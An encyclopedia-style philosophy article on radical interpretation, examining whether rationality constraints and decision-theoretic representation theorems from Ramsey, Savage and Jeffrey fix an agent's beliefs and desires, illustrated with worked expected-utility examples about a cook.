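# Can Ideal Rationality Fix What an Agent Believes and Wants?

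## The problem of working out beliefs and desires from non-mental facts

People explain one another's actions by saying what the agent believes and wants. In an example from Donald Davidson (1917–2003), an American philosopher of mind and language, a cook adds sage to a stew because she wants to improve the taste and believes that sage will do so. Davidson counted the act as intentional because such a belief and desire cause it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. Beliefs and desires are *propositional attitudes*, mental states directed at a proposition, such as believing that it will rain or wanting it to rain. A complete attribution of beliefs and desires to an agent is an *assignment*, which many authors call an interpretation.

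The cook's hand movement also fits a different belief and desire. If she wants to ruin the dinner and believes that sage ruins stews, she has just as good a reason to reach for the jar. Asking her may not help much, because her answer is another action to interpret, and a cook who wanted to ruin the dinner would have a reason to lie. Beliefs and desires produce behaviour only in combination, so an observer who attributes a different belief to her can usually explain the same behaviour by changing the desire to match.

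Many philosophers reply that the right assignment of beliefs and desires is the one that makes the agent rational, given her evidence and everything she does. But more than one assignment may meet that standard.

### Karl and the jungle

David Lewis (1974) gave the problem its best-known form in *Radical Interpretation*. He imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but, at the start, nothing about his mind. These physical facts, which Lewis labels P, include not only Karl's bodily movements but also the light and sound that reach him, the masses and charges of his particles, his physical history, and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. Given P, the task is to "solve for the rest": Karl's beliefs and desires as the interpreter would put them, the same attitudes as Karl would put them in his own language, and the conditions under which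 Karl's sentences are true. Deriving all this from facts stated without mental or semantic terms is the problem of *radical interpretation*. P can include the fact that Karl's fingers moved along a certain path with a certain force, but not that he signed a cheque, since signing a cheque involves an intention.

Davidson had posed a problem under the same name a year earlier. His interpreter is more like a field linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language and watches what she says and does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that nobody can tell what the speaker's sentences mean without knowing what she believes, or what she believes without knowing what they mean. To get started, Davidson's interpreter uses the principle of charity, which in its simplest form means assuming that the speaker is mostly right about her surroundings. If she says "Es regnet"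 whenever it is raining nearby, the interpreter supposes that she believes it is raining and that her sentence means so. He then tests this guess against her other utterances and revises it.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) describes the contrast between Davidson and Lewis as one between behavioural and physical facts. On this account, Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, whereas Lewis's may also use facts about what is inside the head, so two agents who behaved alike could still differ in ways that matter to Lewis's interpreter. That is broadly right, but Davidson's interpreter starts with more than plain behaviour. The interpreter may assume that speakers *hold true* the sentences they sincerely utter, and holding a sentence true is already an attitude. Davidson also denies, in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*,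 that belief, desire and meaning reduce to anything behavioural or neurological, or to one another.

Lewis treated Davidson's task of working out what the sentences Karl accepts mean, and what Karl believes in accepting them, as one part of his own. He suspected that this part might be badly indeterminate on its own, even if the whole problem has a fairly definite solution, because it leaves out the social practice of language and the beliefs Karl shows through what he does when he is not talking.

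### Finding out and making so

Both stories include an interpreter, but the problem is about what determines an agent's beliefs and desires, not how someone could detect them. Lewis warned against confusing the two. He asked, "how do the facts determine these facts?" The all-knowing interpreter only dramatises that question, and the limits on time, memory and data that hamper real observers are irrelevant to it.

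*Underdetermination* means that a given body of facts doesn't single out one assignment of beliefs and desires. A film of the cook's evening may fit both the kindly assignment and the spiteful one, though a film of her whole life might not fit both. *Indeterminacy* means that there is no fact about which assignment is correct, however much anyone knows. W. V. Quine, who taught Davidson, argued that translation between languages is indeterminate.

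Lewis connected underdetermination to indeterminacy by presupposing that two agents who match in every physical respect must also match in what they believe and want. So if all the physical facts are compatible with two assignments of beliefs and desires, no further fact could favour either, and it is indeterminate which is correct. A philosopher who thinks that some facts about consciousness are not fixed by physical facts can reject this inference. Underdetermination by behaviour alone does not establish indeterminacy, because two agents might behave alike but differ internally.

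One answer to the making-so question is *interpretationism*, the view that an agent has the attitudes that the best assignment gives her, and has them because that assignment is best. Readers often attribute this view to Lewis. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott argues from Lewis's later papers and letters that the 1974 article is misleading on this point, and that the view is Davidson's. Lewis took beliefs and desires to be inner states that cause behaviour, and he thought that a state is a particular belief because of the causal role such states typically play in creatures of Karl's kind. Karl could therefore believe he is a fool even if the assignment that fits him best, when he is considered on his own, would leave that belief out.

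The non-mental facts about some systems have become easier to find out. Chalmers observes that Lewis's fiction comes close to a real task with artificial neural networks, since researchers can inspect nearly all of the computation and test what the system would do under other inputs. They still need a theory that links computational states to attitudes before they can identify even one belief, and no complete theory exists.

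### A decision in numbers

Decision theory replaces plain belief and desire with quantities. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A *utility* is a number representing how strongly an agent wants an outcome. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. The standard rule is to choose an option with the highest expected utility.

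Suppose the kindly cook has credence 0.7 that sage would improve the stew and 0.3 that it would spoil it. She gives an improved stew utility 10, a spoiled one 0, and the stew as it stands 4. Then:

- adding sage: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- leaving it out: 4

So she reaches for the jar. Before pouring she sniffs it, and it smells musty. She thinks a musty smell has probability 0.2 if the sage would improve the stew and 0.8 if it would spoil it. The usual rule for learning, *conditionalisation*, makes her new credence in any claim equal to her old credence in that claim on the supposition of the evidence. Her credence that the sage would help becomes

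(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

Adding sage now has an expected utility of about 3.7, less than 4, and she puts the jar back.

The spiteful cook assigns utility 10 to a spoiled stew, 0 to an improved one and 4 to the stew as it stands. Her credence that sage would spoil it is 0.7, so adding sage has an expected utility of 7 for her too. If she reads the smell in the ordinary way, her credence rises to about 0.9 and she adds the sage. An observer who sees the jar go back on the shelf can therefore rule her out, but can't rule out a third cook, who is just as spiteful but takes mustiness for a sign of good sage and so swaps the 0.2 and the 0.8. This cook's credence that the sage would spoil the stew falls to 0.37, and she puts the jar back as well.

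An assignment must therefore fit more than the choice an agent actually makes. On Elliott's reconstruction of Lewis, it must fit how the agent would behave after any course of evidence, including evidence that never arrives. For example, Karl may fear clowns, in the sense that he would run if he saw a red nose, even though he never sees one. Such facts rule out many assignments, but not the third cook if her odd view of mustiness is part of a way of interpreting evidence that is consistently odd throughout.

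### Coherent, reasonable and good enough

The third cook's credences add up to 1, she conditionalises, and she picks the option with the higher expected utility. She therefore meets the demands of *structural rationality*, which is coherence among an agent's attitudes and actions, whatever the attitudes are about. A cook would fail to meet these demands if she had credence 0.7 that sage would help and 0.7 that it would not.

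The third cook lacks *substantive rationality*, which requires attitudes that are reasonable in themselves or given the evidence. People have no good reason to treat a musty smell as a sign of fresh herbs, and it is hard to make sense of wanting to ruin one's own dinner for no further purpose. Elliott finds a similar division in Lewis's later work between principles of "fit", which match attitudes to their causes and effects, and principles of "humanity", which favour some contents over others. The two divisions correspond only loosely, since fit also covers how experience leads to belief. In both, however, a rule for changing one's mind falls on one side and one's starting opinions fall largely on the other. Conditionalisation governs how all three cooks should respond to the smell, but it does not determine what mustiness indicates.

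A separate question is how much rationality to expect. An ideally rational agent has credences that always obey the probability laws, updates them perfectly and always makes the best choice. Lewis thought that people fall far short of this, and Elliott collects passages in which Lewis says so. Perfect updating would need vast memory and calculation, so people take shortcuts, and everyday psychology attributes to them only "a modicum of rationality". Elliott therefore rejects as a myth the common report that Lewis wanted whichever assignment of beliefs and desires makes the agent as rational as possible.

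The difference affects which assignment the interpreter chooses. Suppose the kindly cook sniffs the musty jar and pours anyway. By the figures above, she has made a small mistake. An interpreter who insists that she is ideally rational can remove the mistake by raising the utility of an improved stew from 10 to 11, because 0.37 × 11 is just over 4. This change is easy to make but may well be false, since perhaps she was in a hurry. If the standard is near-enough rationality, the interpreter can call the act a slip, but needs some other ground for deciding when to do so.

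### What "unique" can mean

The claim that an agent has a unique assignment comes in several strengths. The weakest allows for a choice of scale, and anyone who says that there is one assignment means one up to a choice of unit and zero. If we double all the kindly cook's utilities and add 5, an improved stew scores 25, a plain one 13 and a spoiled one 5. With her original credences, adding sage now has an expected utility of 19, against 13 for leaving it out, so she still adds it. The ratio between the gaps also stays the same. Moving from a plain stew to an improved one matters to her one and a half times as much as moving from a spoiled stew to a plain one, so on either scale she adds sage whenever her credence that it will help exceeds 0.4. Lewis set the zero and unit of desire arbitrarily, and Elliott notes that utilities, as most theorists understand them, carry no information beyond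 these comparisons between gaps.

A stronger claim is that, once the scale is settled, one assignment does better than all others by the chosen standard. On the 1974 account, as Elliott restates it, if several assignments tie for best, the truth is indeterminate between them. Lewis left open how many correct assignments there are and how far they may differ. He expected ties where no assignment satisfies every constraint, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he would not accept that two quite different assignments could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, it would show that some constraint was still missing. This policy is reasonable for someone already sure that Karl's beliefs are definite, but it gives a doubter no evidence that they are, since no proof could count against it.

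An opponent of interpretationism can also hold that only one of two assignments is correct even if they tie by every standard of rationality. On this view, the cook determinately wants a good dinner because of something in her brain or her experience. Davidson leaned the other way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared rival assignments to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison suits the doubled utilities very well. It is less convincing for the kindly and spiteful interpretations of the cook, since wanting a dinner to be good and wanting it ruined do not look like two notations for one desire.

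An assignment of beliefs and desires might be determinately correct even if no observer could discover it. Chalmers gives an example from computation. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever halt, so if some attitude depended on such a fact, an interpreter with the complete code might never learn of the attitude.

Epistemologists also use "uniqueness" for a different thesis. *Evidential uniqueness* says that a body of evidence makes exactly one set of beliefs rational, and *permissivism* denies it. Evidential uniqueness would not by itself determine a unique assignment of beliefs and desires. Even if 0.7 were the cook's only rational credence, her adding the sage would fit any utilities on which a credence of 0.7 is high enough for her to add it.

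The main views differ over what determines which assignment of beliefs and desires is correct. Some philosophers and economists think coherent preferences are enough. They rely on representation theorems, which prove that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility for some credences and utilities. Followers of Lewis add constraints on what a person could reasonably believe or want, which would exclude an assignment that gives a cook strange ideas about mustiness. Others look to perception, consciousness or the agent's inner structure, or choose the assignment that best explains what the agent does, as scientists choose among hypotheses. Some, like Davidson, accept that more than one assignment can pass every legitimate test, and that no hidden fact then makes one of them right.

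## The view that coherent preferences are enough

The representation theorems seem to show that if a person's preferences are coherent, anyone who knows enough of them can work out what she believes and how strongly. The kindly cook and the spiteful cook both add sage to the stew, but they choose differently when offered a good dinner or a ruined one with no sage involved. Given enough comparisons of this kind, only one set of credences and one set of utilities seem to fit a person's preferences, apart from the choice of unit and zero for the utilities.

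Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, reject this approach but first state the best case for it. Lewis regarded decision theory as a systematic version of common sense about belief, desire and choice. If he was right, its axioms describe part of what it is to believe and want things, so an agent whose preferences fit only one pair of credences and utilities must have those credences and utilities. If people's actions also reveal their preferences, an interpreter can work out their beliefs from their bodily movements. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, also oppose the approach but mention a further attraction, which is that the theorems would justify putting numbers on belief and desire, which everyday talk leaves vague.

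### Ramsey's way of measuring belief

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey set out the method in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". An agent's choice about a single bet depends on both belief and desire, as the cook's choice does, but Ramsey noticed that an interpreter can identify one credence, one half, without knowing how much the agent wants anything.

The interpreter looks for a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself, such as that a coin in another room lands heads. Ramsey called such propositions *ethically neutral*. The interpreter then takes two outcomes, one of which the agent prefers, such as stew and dry bread for dinner, where she prefers the stew. She can choose either stew if the coin lands heads and bread otherwise, or bread if it lands heads and stew otherwise. She would prefer the first option if she thought heads more likely, and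 the second if she thought tails more likely. So if she is indifferent, her credence in heads is 0.5.

The interpreter can now use the coin to build a scale of utility. Let A be worth 1 and B be worth 0. An outcome C that she likes exactly as much as "A if heads, otherwise B" must be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An outcome D that she likes exactly as much as "C if heads, otherwise B" must be worth 0.25. The interpreter can keep halving the gaps to place other outcomes to any precision, provided that there is always some outcome with the midpoint value.

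With the utilities in hand, the interpreter can measure her credence in other things. Let p be the proposition that it will rain tonight, and suppose she is indifferent between D for certain and "A if p, otherwise B". The two must have the same expected utility, so if x is her credence in p,

0.25 = x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0

and x is 0.25. In general, her credence in p is the distance from B to D as a fraction of the distance from B to A.

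According to *Ramsey's representation theorem* (Bradley 2004), Ramsey meant this to solve a problem of measurement, and Bradley thinks that in many ways nobody has improved on his solution. The proof adapts a theory that Otto Hölder had developed for quantities such as length. Ramsey left some details unfinished, and Bradley quotes his explanation that filling them in would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". But a measuring procedure normally presupposes something to measure. Interpretationists need the stronger claim that her preferences make it the case that she has credence 0.25 in rain.

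### Savage's theorem and Davidson's experiment

L. J. Savage, an American statistician, did without the neutral coin in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with a set of states the world might be in and a set of consequences an agent might care about, and he defined an act as any function that assigns a consequence to each state. The agent has preferences among acts. Savage's axioms require, among other things, that these preferences be complete and transitive, that her choice between two acts depend only on the states in which they differ, and that an act get better when a better consequence replaces a worse one. He also assumed that there are infinitely many states and that she has preferences about every act his definition allows.

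Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet all these conditions, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to the choice of unit and zero point, such that she prefers one act to another just when its expected utility is higher. Her credences are inferred from her preferences among bets. If she would rather stake a prize on rain than the same prize on snow, she counts as thinking rain more likely. Savage's theorem is one of many such results. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, mentions a 1981 review that covered 28 of them.

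Davidson wanted to use a theorem of this kind to interpret a speaker whose language nobody yet understands. He admired Ramsey's method but could not begin with it, because the interpreter has to describe the gambles to the speaker in words. He turned instead to the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which agents have preferences among propositions, and replaced the propositions with sentences. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the procedure, the interpreter presents pairs of uninterpreted sentences and observes which of each pair the speaker would rather have true. From the pattern of these choices, the interpreter identifies a word that means "not both X and Y". "And", "or" and "not" can all be defined from this connective, so the interpreter now knows the logical structure of the language. The interpreter then uses a representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, which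 the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved, to derive the speaker's credences and utilities for the sentences. The speaker holds true the sentences in which her credence is high enough. The interpreter applies the principle of charity only at this stage, to match those sentences with conditions in the world.

Davidson's earlier account started from holding true, so this is an advance if it works. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are puzzled about how it could begin, because when a speaker picks one sentence over another, an interpreter who understands neither has no obvious way to tell whether she wants it to be true or thinks it is. They also report the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's objection that Bolker's theorem requires more propositions than any language has sentences.

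### When the value of an outcome depends on the state

The more serious problem is that Savage's uniqueness claim assumes that a consequence is worth the same in every state. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to serve dinner in the garden or the kitchen, and two interpreters describe her as follows.

| | Credence in rain | Credence in dry | Garden: rain, dry | Kitchen: rain, dry | Expected utility |
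|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interpreter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2, 10 | 5, 5 | Garden 6, kitchen 5 |
| Second interpreter | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.25, 25 | 3.125, 12.5 | Garden 6, kitchen 5 |

The second interpreter has multiplied every utility by 0.625 if it rains and by 2.5 if it stays dry. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, the changes in utility cancel the changes in probability, for these options and any others. The first interpreter says she has no idea whether it will rain, while the second says she is fairly sure it will, but that any dinner matters four times as much to her on a dry evening.

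Elliott (2026) gives the general recipe in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. We replace the original credences p with any other probability function c that gives some credence to every state to which p gives some, and multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/c(s). Almost any credences will do, including ones that reverse the agent's view of which state is more likely. Her preferences still satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the theorem still applies and yields "unique" credences, but they are unique only among assignments on which a kitchen dinner is worth the same, wet or dry.

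A defender of Savage can say that a properly described consequence mentions everything the agent cares about. If she minds the weather, "kitchen dinner on a wet evening" and "kitchen dinner on a dry evening" are different consequences. But Savage also assumed that an act can assign any consequence to any state, so there would have to be an act that gives her dinner on a dry evening when it is raining.

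Another possible reply is to ask her whether she would rather have a kitchen dinner on a wet evening or on a dry one. Her answer would separate the two assignments, because the first interpreter expects her to be indifferent and the second expects her to strongly prefer the dry evening. But she cannot choose the weather, so no choice between acts will show which she prefers.

### Jeffrey's theory and the optimistic cook

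Jeffrey's theory includes comparisons like that one. It uses only propositions, rather than separating acts, states and consequences. Preferring X to Y is roughly preferring the news that X to the news that Y. The utility of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true. By convention, a proposition that is certain to be true has desirability 0, because it carries no news.

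Bolker's theorem for this theory does not give unique credences even when the axioms hold perfectly. If *prob* and *des* are credences and desirabilities that fit an agent's preferences, then so are

des′(X) = (a·des(X) + b) / (c·des(X) + d)

prob′(X) = prob(X) × (c·des(X) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d such that ad − bc is positive, c·des(X) + d is positive for every proposition X with non-zero credence, and c·des(X) + d equals 1 when X is certain. The formula for des′ is a *fractional linear transformation*. If c is 0, it merely changes the unit and zero, and the credences stay put. Otherwise the credences change too.

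Suppose a cook has credence 0.5 in a good dinner, worth 1 to her, and 0.5 in a bad one, worth −1. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. For the good dinner, c·des + d is 1.5, so the new credence is 0.75 and the new utility is 1/1.5 = 2/3. For the bad dinner, c·des + d is 0.5, so the new credence is 0.25 and the new utility is −1/0.5 = −2. The second assignment makes her an optimist who is less excited by good dinners and more upset by bad ones. In both assignments, a good dinner is better news than no news, and a bad one is worse. Credence times utility is also the same in both, at 0.5 for the good dinner and −0.5 for the bad one, and in Jeffrey's theory preferences determine only this product once the scale is set.

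The optimist can even disagree with the original about which of two things is more likely. With the same a, b, c and d, and a middling dinner as a third possibility:

| | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original credence | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Original utility | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| New credence | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| New utility | 2/3 | 0 | −2 |

The cook originally thought a middling dinner was most likely, and now she thinks a good one is. All her preferences stay the same, including those about less specific news such as "the dinner won't be bad". That news has a utility of about 0.43 in the original assignment and 0.35 in the new one, and in both assignments it ranks between a good dinner and a middling one.

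Hattiangadi and Stefánsson go too far when they conclude that, for almost any two propositions whose credence and utility are not close to zero, an agent's preferences fail to settle which she finds more likely. In their example, a woman called Karla considers having a successful career along with either snow in London or snow in Copenhagen. If Karla doesn't care where it snows, the two propositions are equally desirable, so the formula above multiplies their credences by the same number and the likelier one stays likelier. Her preferences therefore do settle which she thinks more likely. Preferences may fail to settle this when one proposition is much more desirable than the other, as with the dinners. There are still many such cases, because people have beliefs about things they care about to very different degrees.

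This is a particular problem for Davidson. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's example, one assignment gives two of Karla's sentences credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and a rival assignment reverses them. If she holds a sentence true when her credence in it exceeds about 0.5, the interpreter doesn't know which of the two she holds true, so he can't tell which translation makes more of her beliefs true.

An agent's credences would still be unique if her utilities were unbounded, with no limit to how good or how bad things could be for her. The number c·des(X) + d must be positive for every X. If c is above 0, a bad enough proposition makes it negative, and if c is below 0, a good enough one does, so c must be 0. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the condition as always having something better to prefer, but this is too weak, since utilities of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keep rising without ever reaching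 1. They are more convincing when they doubt that people's utilities are unbounded at all. Unbounded utilities also lead to the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has infinite expected utility though hardly anyone would pay much for it. And it would be odd if people needed limitless desires to have definite beliefs.

### Other rules for the same preferences

All of these rivals maximise expected utility. Lyle Zynda, an American philosopher, pointed out in 2000 that an agent with the same preferences might be following some other rule. In a version of his example from *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, credences run from 1 to 10. To convert an ordinary credence, multiply it by 9 and add 1. The kindly cook's credence of 0.7 that sage will help becomes 7.3, and her credence of 0.3 that it will spoil the stew becomes 3.7. These add up to 11, although certainty is only 10,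 so they break the laws of probability on any scale. But suppose she scores an option by multiplying each outcome's utility by the new number, subtracting the utility once, and adding up the results. Then:

- adding sage: (7.3 × 10 − 10) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 63
- leaving it out: 10 × 4 − 4 = 36

The scores are nine times the old expected utilities of 7 and 4, and the same holds for every option, so she always makes the same choices. Savage's theorem singles out one probability function on the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. It does not show that she has probabilities or follows that rule.

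Elliott replies that this rival description gives the same credences in a different format. People normally measure length so that the lengths of two rods laid end to end add up. They could instead use powers of ten, writing 100 for two metres and 1,000 for three, and then multiply to get 100,000 for five metres. Laws of physics that mention length would need rewriting, but the rods would not change. The two descriptions in Zynda's example meet Elliott's proposed conditions for expressing the same psychology: they yield the same preferences, one fixed rule converts each credence number into its counterpart, and a second fixed rule, independent of the first, does the same for utilities.

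Other examples fail. Suppose the cook's credence that sage will help is only 0.49, but she likes risk and weights the better outcome of a gamble by the square root of her credence in it. That square root is 0.7, so adding sage again scores 7. Elliott argues that, if attitudes to risk are separate from beliefs, this state of mind differs from being 70% confident and neutral about risk. The two accounts of the dinner in the garden also describe different states of mind, since the second interpreter had to adjust the utilities to suit the new credences. By the same test, the optimistic cook is a real rival, because the new assignment turns a credence of 0.3 into 0.45 for a good dinner and 0.15 for a bad one.

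Zynda himself treated as real only what all the fitting descriptions have in common. On this view, the cook really does think sage is more likely to help than not, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. People would instantly stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would have to think about whether to stake it on Bush or Dick Cheney being one. The size of the gap between credences seems to explain the difference. Zynda's policy also rules out more than he intended. The rival accounts of the dinner in the garden differ even on whether the woman thinks rain is more likely than not, so if they count as fitting descriptions, there would be no fact about that either.

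### Being describable and being so

Even a unique description might be false. Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan will endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, the theorem still assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow. Easwaran (2014) also remarks in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that such theorems don't show that a probability function built from preferences must match the agent's degrees of belief.

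The natural reply is that Holmes's condition is impossible. If nothing he is disposed to choose reflects Moriarty's beliefs, it is hard to see what would make those beliefs his. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and ask what kind of claim it is. It is a poor generalisation about people, since psychologists have found that people regularly violate the axioms. It could be restricted to agents who satisfy the axioms, but nobody has evidence about the minds of such agents. They might satisfy the axioms by following a rule with no numbers in it.

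If the reply is instead a definition of "credence" and "utility", it cannot be false, but it may no longer be about what those words originally meant. On this definition, real people have no credences, because they violate the axioms. The advice to maximise expected utility also becomes pointless, because nobody who has credences in the new sense could fail to follow it.

This dilemma does less damage to Lewis than to someone who equates each person's beliefs with a pattern in that person's preferences. Lewis identified mental states by the roles they typically play, so he could say that the injured Holmes is in a state that usually makes people act like Moriarty, even though it doesn't make Holmes do so. He also needed decision theory to be only roughly true of people. Meacham and Weisberg object that a rough connection gives up the precision that made the theorems attractive, and that rival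 theories of choice describe people more accurately.

The philosopher David Christensen proposed treating the connection between credences and preferences as a requirement of rationality. Someone more confident of B than of A ought to prefer staking a prize on B. On this view, the injured Holmes would be possible but irrational. An interpreter who assumes that the agent is rational could still use the connection to find her credences. But the requirement concerns only the order of her credences. Meacham and Weisberg give a formula, 1/(1 − x) − 2, that turns a credence of 0.5 into 0 and one of 0.9 into 8. The formula preserves the order, so the new numbers satisfy Christensen's requirement whenever the old ones do.

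### The search for a better theorem

Several decision theorists have strengthened Jeffrey's theory to get unique credences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that each attempt fails the interpreter because it either still allows rival credences, demands too much of ordinary agents, or relies on facts about the agent that could not be learned from any physical description.

They think Savage's theorem demands too much because it requires preferences about *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu later showed that two constant acts are enough. But if Karla thinks a meteorite might soon wipe out humanity, each of those acts must still have the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Such an act seems impossible, and she need not have any preference about it. The theorist also invents Savage's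 states and consequences. Whether they match the way Karla divides up the possibilities is a fact about her mind, which the interpreter is trying to discover.

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, added to Jeffrey's theory a basic relation of being more confident in one thing than in another. Facts about this relation, together with preferences, yield unique credences, but an interpreter who had those facts would already know part of what Karla believes from a source other than her preferences. Bradley, in work separate from his study of Ramsey, added preferences between conditionals. In his example, someone might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if it is beef. An observer can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no choice of dinner reveals which conditional she would rather have true.

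Defenders can reply to the worry about constant acts with Elliott's observation that Savage need only assume that such acts are possible, not that they are available to the agent. Their possibility depends on how finely the agent divides consequences. If she cares about only two or three things, there may well be, for each of them, an act that secures it in every state. This helps more with simple agents than with people, most of whom care about many things. Defenders can also deny that every believer must satisfy the axioms exactly, and Davidson could accept some of the remaining rivals as harmless. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson concede that a future theorem might do better, but they doubt it, because a theorem weak enough to apply to everybody seems bound to fail to separate credence from utility.

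### Why choices do not reveal preferences

Every theorem so far starts from preferences, and a complete set of preferences includes far more than anyone ever acts on. Economists usually infer the rest from hypothetical choices. They assume that if an agent would choose soup when her only options were soup and bread, she prefers soup to bread. Elliott argues that this assumption doesn't hold in general, and that the theorems therefore can't show how choices determine beliefs and desires.

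Suppose an agent ranks a hundred options from 1 to 100. She will take option 1, so her choice doesn't show how she ranks 83 and 84. Now suppose that 83 and 84 are her only options. If her beliefs are the same as before, it is a mystery why she no longer tries to take option 1. If she has noticed that the other 98 options are gone, her beliefs have changed, perhaps a lot, because a world in which she could do only those two things would be very unlike ours, and her choice would depend on these new beliefs.

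Suppose a cook would ordinarily rather read the newspaper than call the fire brigade. If she found that these were her only options, she might well conclude that something was badly wrong and make the call. An observer who inferred her ordinary preferences from this choice would get them backwards.

In the imagined case, she discovers that she can do nothing except 83 or 84, and this upsets her beliefs about causes and effects. She therefore learns more than that she will do one of the two. She could learn that much just by learning what she was going to choose, while still believing that the other options were open to her. Identifying her options is also difficult because they depend partly on what she thinks she can do. The interpreter needs to know some of her beliefs before treating any of her movements as a choice between options.

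Lewis relied on how an agent would behave after different evidence, not on choices from imaginary menus. Elliott argues that this also leaves most of her preferences open. To find out how she ranks 83 and 84, an interpreter would need a course of experience from which she learned only that she will do one or the other, but she would always learn more than that from sights and sounds.

One reply to this argument is that small changes to a menu may leave an agent's beliefs nearly as they were, which Elliott grants. If a shop runs out of one kind of bread, her choice among the rest is good evidence of what she prefers. Ramsey's bets on dinners may disturb her beliefs no more than this, so they might measure some of her credences quite well. But the theorems need preferences over a vast range of options, most of which are very different from a choice between kinds of bread.

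A defender can also treat preferences as inner states that the agent has whether or not she could act on them. The theorems then describe how preferences, credences and utilities fit together within a mind, and Elliott thinks they may be useful for that. *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts* (Cozic and Hill 2015) examines a related use, in which the theorems serve to define terms such as "belief" and "desire". Treating preferences as inner states still leaves radical interpretation with a problem, because a preference for soup over bread is itself a propositional attitude, and the interpreter would have to identify it from physical facts before applying any theorem.

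The boldest defence is *constructivism*, the view that preferences are fundamental and that credences and utilities are only our way of describing patterns in them. A constructivist would say that the two interpreters of the dinner in the garden have described the same preferences in two ways, and that there is nothing else to get right. This means there is no fact about whether the woman expects rain. But a belief that it will rain does more than guide choices between the garden and the kitchen. Meacham and Weisberg point out that beliefs are also connected to perception, memory, fear and anger. Beliefs also affect surprise, which is not a preference. A dry evening should surprise the woman more if her credence in rain is 0.8 than if it is 0.5.

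## Why evidence and action leave rival assignments standing

Lewis's interpreter starts from what a person would do after different courses of evidence, rather than from preferences. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) argued in about a page that even a complete set of such facts would fall far short of settling the person's beliefs and desires. Elliott spells out the steps of this argument.

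### Moving credence between worlds

Lewis describes an agent by two functions over possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. One gives her credences before she has had any experience. The other gives her basic values, meaning how good each world would be by her standards. An assignment of both functions fits her if, whatever course of evidence she conditionalises on, it ranks what she would then do at least as high as any alternative.

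We can sort the worlds into groups, where two worlds belong to the same group if the agent experiences and does exactly the same things in both throughout her life, even if they differ in every other respect. Suppose one of the cook's groups contains three worlds that differ only in how much life there is on planets she will never hear about. The numbers below are Elliott's.

| | No life | Some life | Plenty of life | Whole group |
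|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credences | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 in total |
| First values | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 on average |
| Second credences | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 in total |
| Second values | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 on average |

The average value of a group is weighted by credence:

- first assignment: (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7
- second assignment: (0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7

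On the first assignment, the cook thinks the world with plenty of life is the most likely of the three, and she likes it best. On the second, she has ruled that world out and likes it least.

The cook's choices are the same on both assignments. She behaves identically in all three worlds, so any option open to her includes the whole group or none of it. Suppose an option includes this group and another group with credence 0.2 and average value 3. Its expected utility is (0.6 × 7 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.8 = 6 on both assignments. New evidence doesn't distinguish the assignments either. The cook has the same experiences in all three worlds, so whatever she learns rules out all of them or none. If it rules out none, conditionalisation multiplies their credences by the same number, and their average value stays at 7 on both assignments.

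Asking her what she thinks doesn't help. If she says that the universe must be full of life, she says so in all three worlds. On the second assignment she doesn't believe it, but saying it has the same expected utility for her as on the first.

The optimistic cook in Jeffrey's theory had all the same preferences as the original cook. Here the preferences differ, though she never gets to act on the ones that do. One assignment makes her prefer plenty of life to none, and the other makes her prefer none to plenty.

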